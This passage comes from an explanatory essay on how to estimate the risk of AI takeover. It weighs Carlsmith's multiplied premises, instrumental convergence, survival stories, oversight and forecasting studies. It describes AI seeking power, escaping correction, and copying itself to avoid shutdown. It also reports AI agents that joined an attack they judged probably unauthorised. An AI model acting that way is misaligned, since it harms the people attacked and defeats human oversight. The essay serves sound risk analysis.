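Someone who thinks nobody will build such systems could get the same result by lowering premise 1 to 6.5%. That estimate is harder to defend now than in 2021, because AI has since done well in tests of hacking and persuasion. Raising premise 1 to 95% would increase Carlsmith's original total to 7.5%, but a skeptic who kept premise 5 at 4% would still be below 1%. Fast progress in AI therefore shouldn't greatly alarm someone whose main doubt is whether ability brings power.

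The 4% is a stronger claim than it looks, however, because premise 5 matters only if the first four are true. In that scenario, companies have already put these systems to work, and the systems have already done as much damage as about six Hurricane Katrinas. Many of the skeptics' best arguments concern a lone AI working in secret, so they are much weaker in this scenario.

Carlsmith thinks the situation would be dire by then, but not hopeless. After smaller disasters, governments could pass laws and sign agreements, and companies could recall their products. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and that people have held back from cloning humans. But these corrections could come too late if AI improved very quickly. They could also fail if safer systems were more expensive or less capable, because careful developers would lose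 business to reckless ones.

A skeptic should also allow for being wrong. Suppose premise 5 has a 1% chance of being true if the skeptic's argument is sound, and a 40% chance if it isn't. To give the premise a 4% chance overall, the skeptic has to be about 92% sure of the argument. Someone who was 75% sure should give it about 11%, which makes the total risk 1.4%. A tenfold reduction in the estimated risk is possible, but requires a lot of confidence about a world very unlike today's.

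### What multiplication can miss

Carlsmith lists several ways in which multiplying premises can mislead. People may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so judge the later ones by today's conditions. The number of premises can also affect the answer. Someone who gives every premise 80%, out of reluctance to go higher, will arrive at 26% with six premises and 7% with twelve, even if the longer list only divides the same events more finely. As a check, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits he was already used to his earlier numbers.

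The product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. When he tried low and high values for every premise, his total ranged from about 1% to 40%, so the skeptic's 0.5% is just below the bottom of his range. He also warns that most people he discusses the subject with are worried about AI, which may have influenced him.

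His estimate excludes, by design, cases where AI gives people too much power, so a skeptic who assigns a lower probability to premise 5 has not addressed the risk of coups or entrenchment. Some changes could lower one risk and raise the other. If better alignment methods halved the probability of premise 3, the risk from power-seeking AI would also halve, but a would-be dictator would have AI he could rely on. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

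*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk differently. Let *p₁* be the chance that AI transforms the economy, *p₂* the chance that it then takes over, *p₃* the chance that it is misaligned, and *p₄* the chance that people can't correct it even though it is well aligned. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is:

p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

Doubts about capability lower *p₁* or *p₂*, and so reduce the total in proportion. But in this model the best outcome, explosive growth and abundance, comes only if a well-aligned AI that people can still correct takes charge, so the same doubts should also lower a skeptic's estimate of AI's benefits. The paper's "takeover" is therefore broader than a loss of control that humans can't reverse.

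### Doubts about motive

People can also reach a low estimate without doubting AI's capability. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions "instrumental convergence", a central reason for expecting AI to seek power. It is the idea that power helps with nearly any goal, so agents with very different goals will all pursue it.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For Carlsmith's argument to work, someone has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept a catastrophe to gain power.

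Thorstad argues that the known examples of misaligned goals come nowhere near this. Many involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys in a game and neglected the chests they opened. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. That is weak evidence, because a model's answer in a chat may not match its behaviour as an agent. In the July attack on Hugging Face, some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and then joined it. But that attack fell far short of overthrowing humanity, so it doesn't refute Thorstad's argument.

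His argument bears on premises 3 and 4. If it lowered premise 4 from 65% to 6.5%, the total would fall to 0.5%, even for someone who kept premise 5 at 40%. Someone who also accepted the skeptic's 4% for premise 5 would get 0.05%.

That last figure is probably too low, because an AI's motive to seek power depends partly on its capability. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision theory to work out when instrumental convergence lets us predict what an agent will do. Often it doesn't, because we can't tell which option brings more power without knowing the agent's goals. A seat in parliament might be more useful for one goal and a fortune for another. But the prediction becomes more reliable when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would be more useful for either goal than a seat or a fortune.

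Multiplying the average chance that AI tries to take over by the average chance that it succeeds understates the risk if the AI most likely to succeed is also the most likely to try. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI is equally likely to turn out strong or weak compared with its opponents. Strong AI tries to take over 60% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, while weak AI tries 10% of the time and succeeds in 2%. Multiplying the averages (35% and 46%) gives 16%, while the actual risk is 27%. Carlsmith's method avoids this mistake if people judge each premise as though the earlier ones were true, but that is hard to do.

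### Four ways to survive

Another way to estimate the risk is to start from the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues. Their argument for danger has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each story, one of these premises is false.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Is it a doubt about capability? |
|---|---|---|
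| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Yes |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Only in part: such AI is possible, but nobody builds it |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity | No, it is a doubt about motive |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | In part: the AI can't hide from people or resist them |

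The stories work like slices of Swiss cheese, in which a disaster has to find a hole in every slice. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the chances that each story comes true, given that the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is:

(1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c) × (1 − d)

The next table shows how much confidence a person needs to reach a given total.

| Total risk | Chance needed for each story, if all four are equally likely | Chance needed for one story, if the other three are at 50% | Chance needed for one story alone |
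|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 20% | 90% |
| 1% | 68% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Someone who relies only on the technical plateau to put the risk at 1% has to be 99% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful. Someone who is moderately confident in each of the four stories can reach the same estimate. But the stories can fail together. Fierce competition between companies or countries, for instance, would make a ban less likely and oversight weaker.

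Estimates of the risk also depend on the period they cover. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues, in a reply to critics, consider failures over thousands of years. If oversight had a 99.9% chance of working in any given year, independently of other years, it would have only a 37% chance of working for 1,000 years in a row. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that humans could deter vastly more powerful AI systems. A capability skeptic can reply that such systems will never exist, but then the technical plateau has to last for thousands of years too.

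### Two groups that tried to agree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts on subjects related to the risks. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work and paid for the project, recommended many of them.

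For eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and made forecasts. They also held one-on-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, both groups could describe the other side's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they disagreed.

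The skeptics and the worried group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

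The definition excludes an AI takeover that leaves most people alive, so the skeptics' 0.12% is not their estimate of the chance of a takeover. One worried participant lowered their estimate partly because a takeover without such a catastrophe had come to seem more likely. The groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1% and the worried group's was 32%, so they disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive.

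Both the skeptics and the worried participants thought that someone would probably build very capable AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the gap in the two groups' risk estimates to disagreements about how soon AI will be far beyond humans in every relevant field, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. Doubts about capability account for much of this disagreement, but they are mostly doubts about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become.

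The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. But the two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. The skeptics generally expected the world to change slowly. The worried group thought more about how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

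Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In a typical pair of one skeptic and one worried participant, the estimates of the risk were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer could be expected to narrow that gap by only 1.2 points. News about the economy or progress in many other AI abilities looked even less useful.

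This is partly because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or higher, because those cases alone would bring the average above 0.1%. Someone with a very low estimate should therefore think a large increase unlikely, although surprising evidence could still cause one.

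Some of the skeptics considered even their own estimates alarming. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. A capability skeptic can estimate a much lower risk and still support strong precautions.

### What public speakers and AI researchers think

The study had few participants, and the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a much larger group, guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break what guests said about AI risk into conclusions and the reasons for them. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs, including pairs from guests who had never met.

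About 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, such as whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one. Another 26% were about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. LeCun and the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treated extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about whether progress would be slow enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

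Optimistic guests often argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, while pessimistic guests often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would have no place for humans in its plans. Both could be right, since the first argument is about when superintelligence will arrive and the second is about what it would do. The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern, because the guests are a select group and language models did the sorting. The general pattern matches what Rosenberg and colleagues found through months of direct debate.

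Surveys of AI researchers cover many more people but give less insight into their reasons. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023 of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median answer was 10%.

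The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Mentioning a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. A difference of a few percentage points between surveys may therefore reflect wording more than opinion.

Rendall and colleagues note that more than half of these researchers saw at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would advance more than ten times faster. Their fairly low estimates of catastrophe must therefore come largely from doubts about something other than the pace of change, perhaps AI's motives or its power to overcome resistance. They also answered before most of the tests and incidents that now provide evidence about capability.

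Many AI researchers may not have considered the arguments in detail. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.
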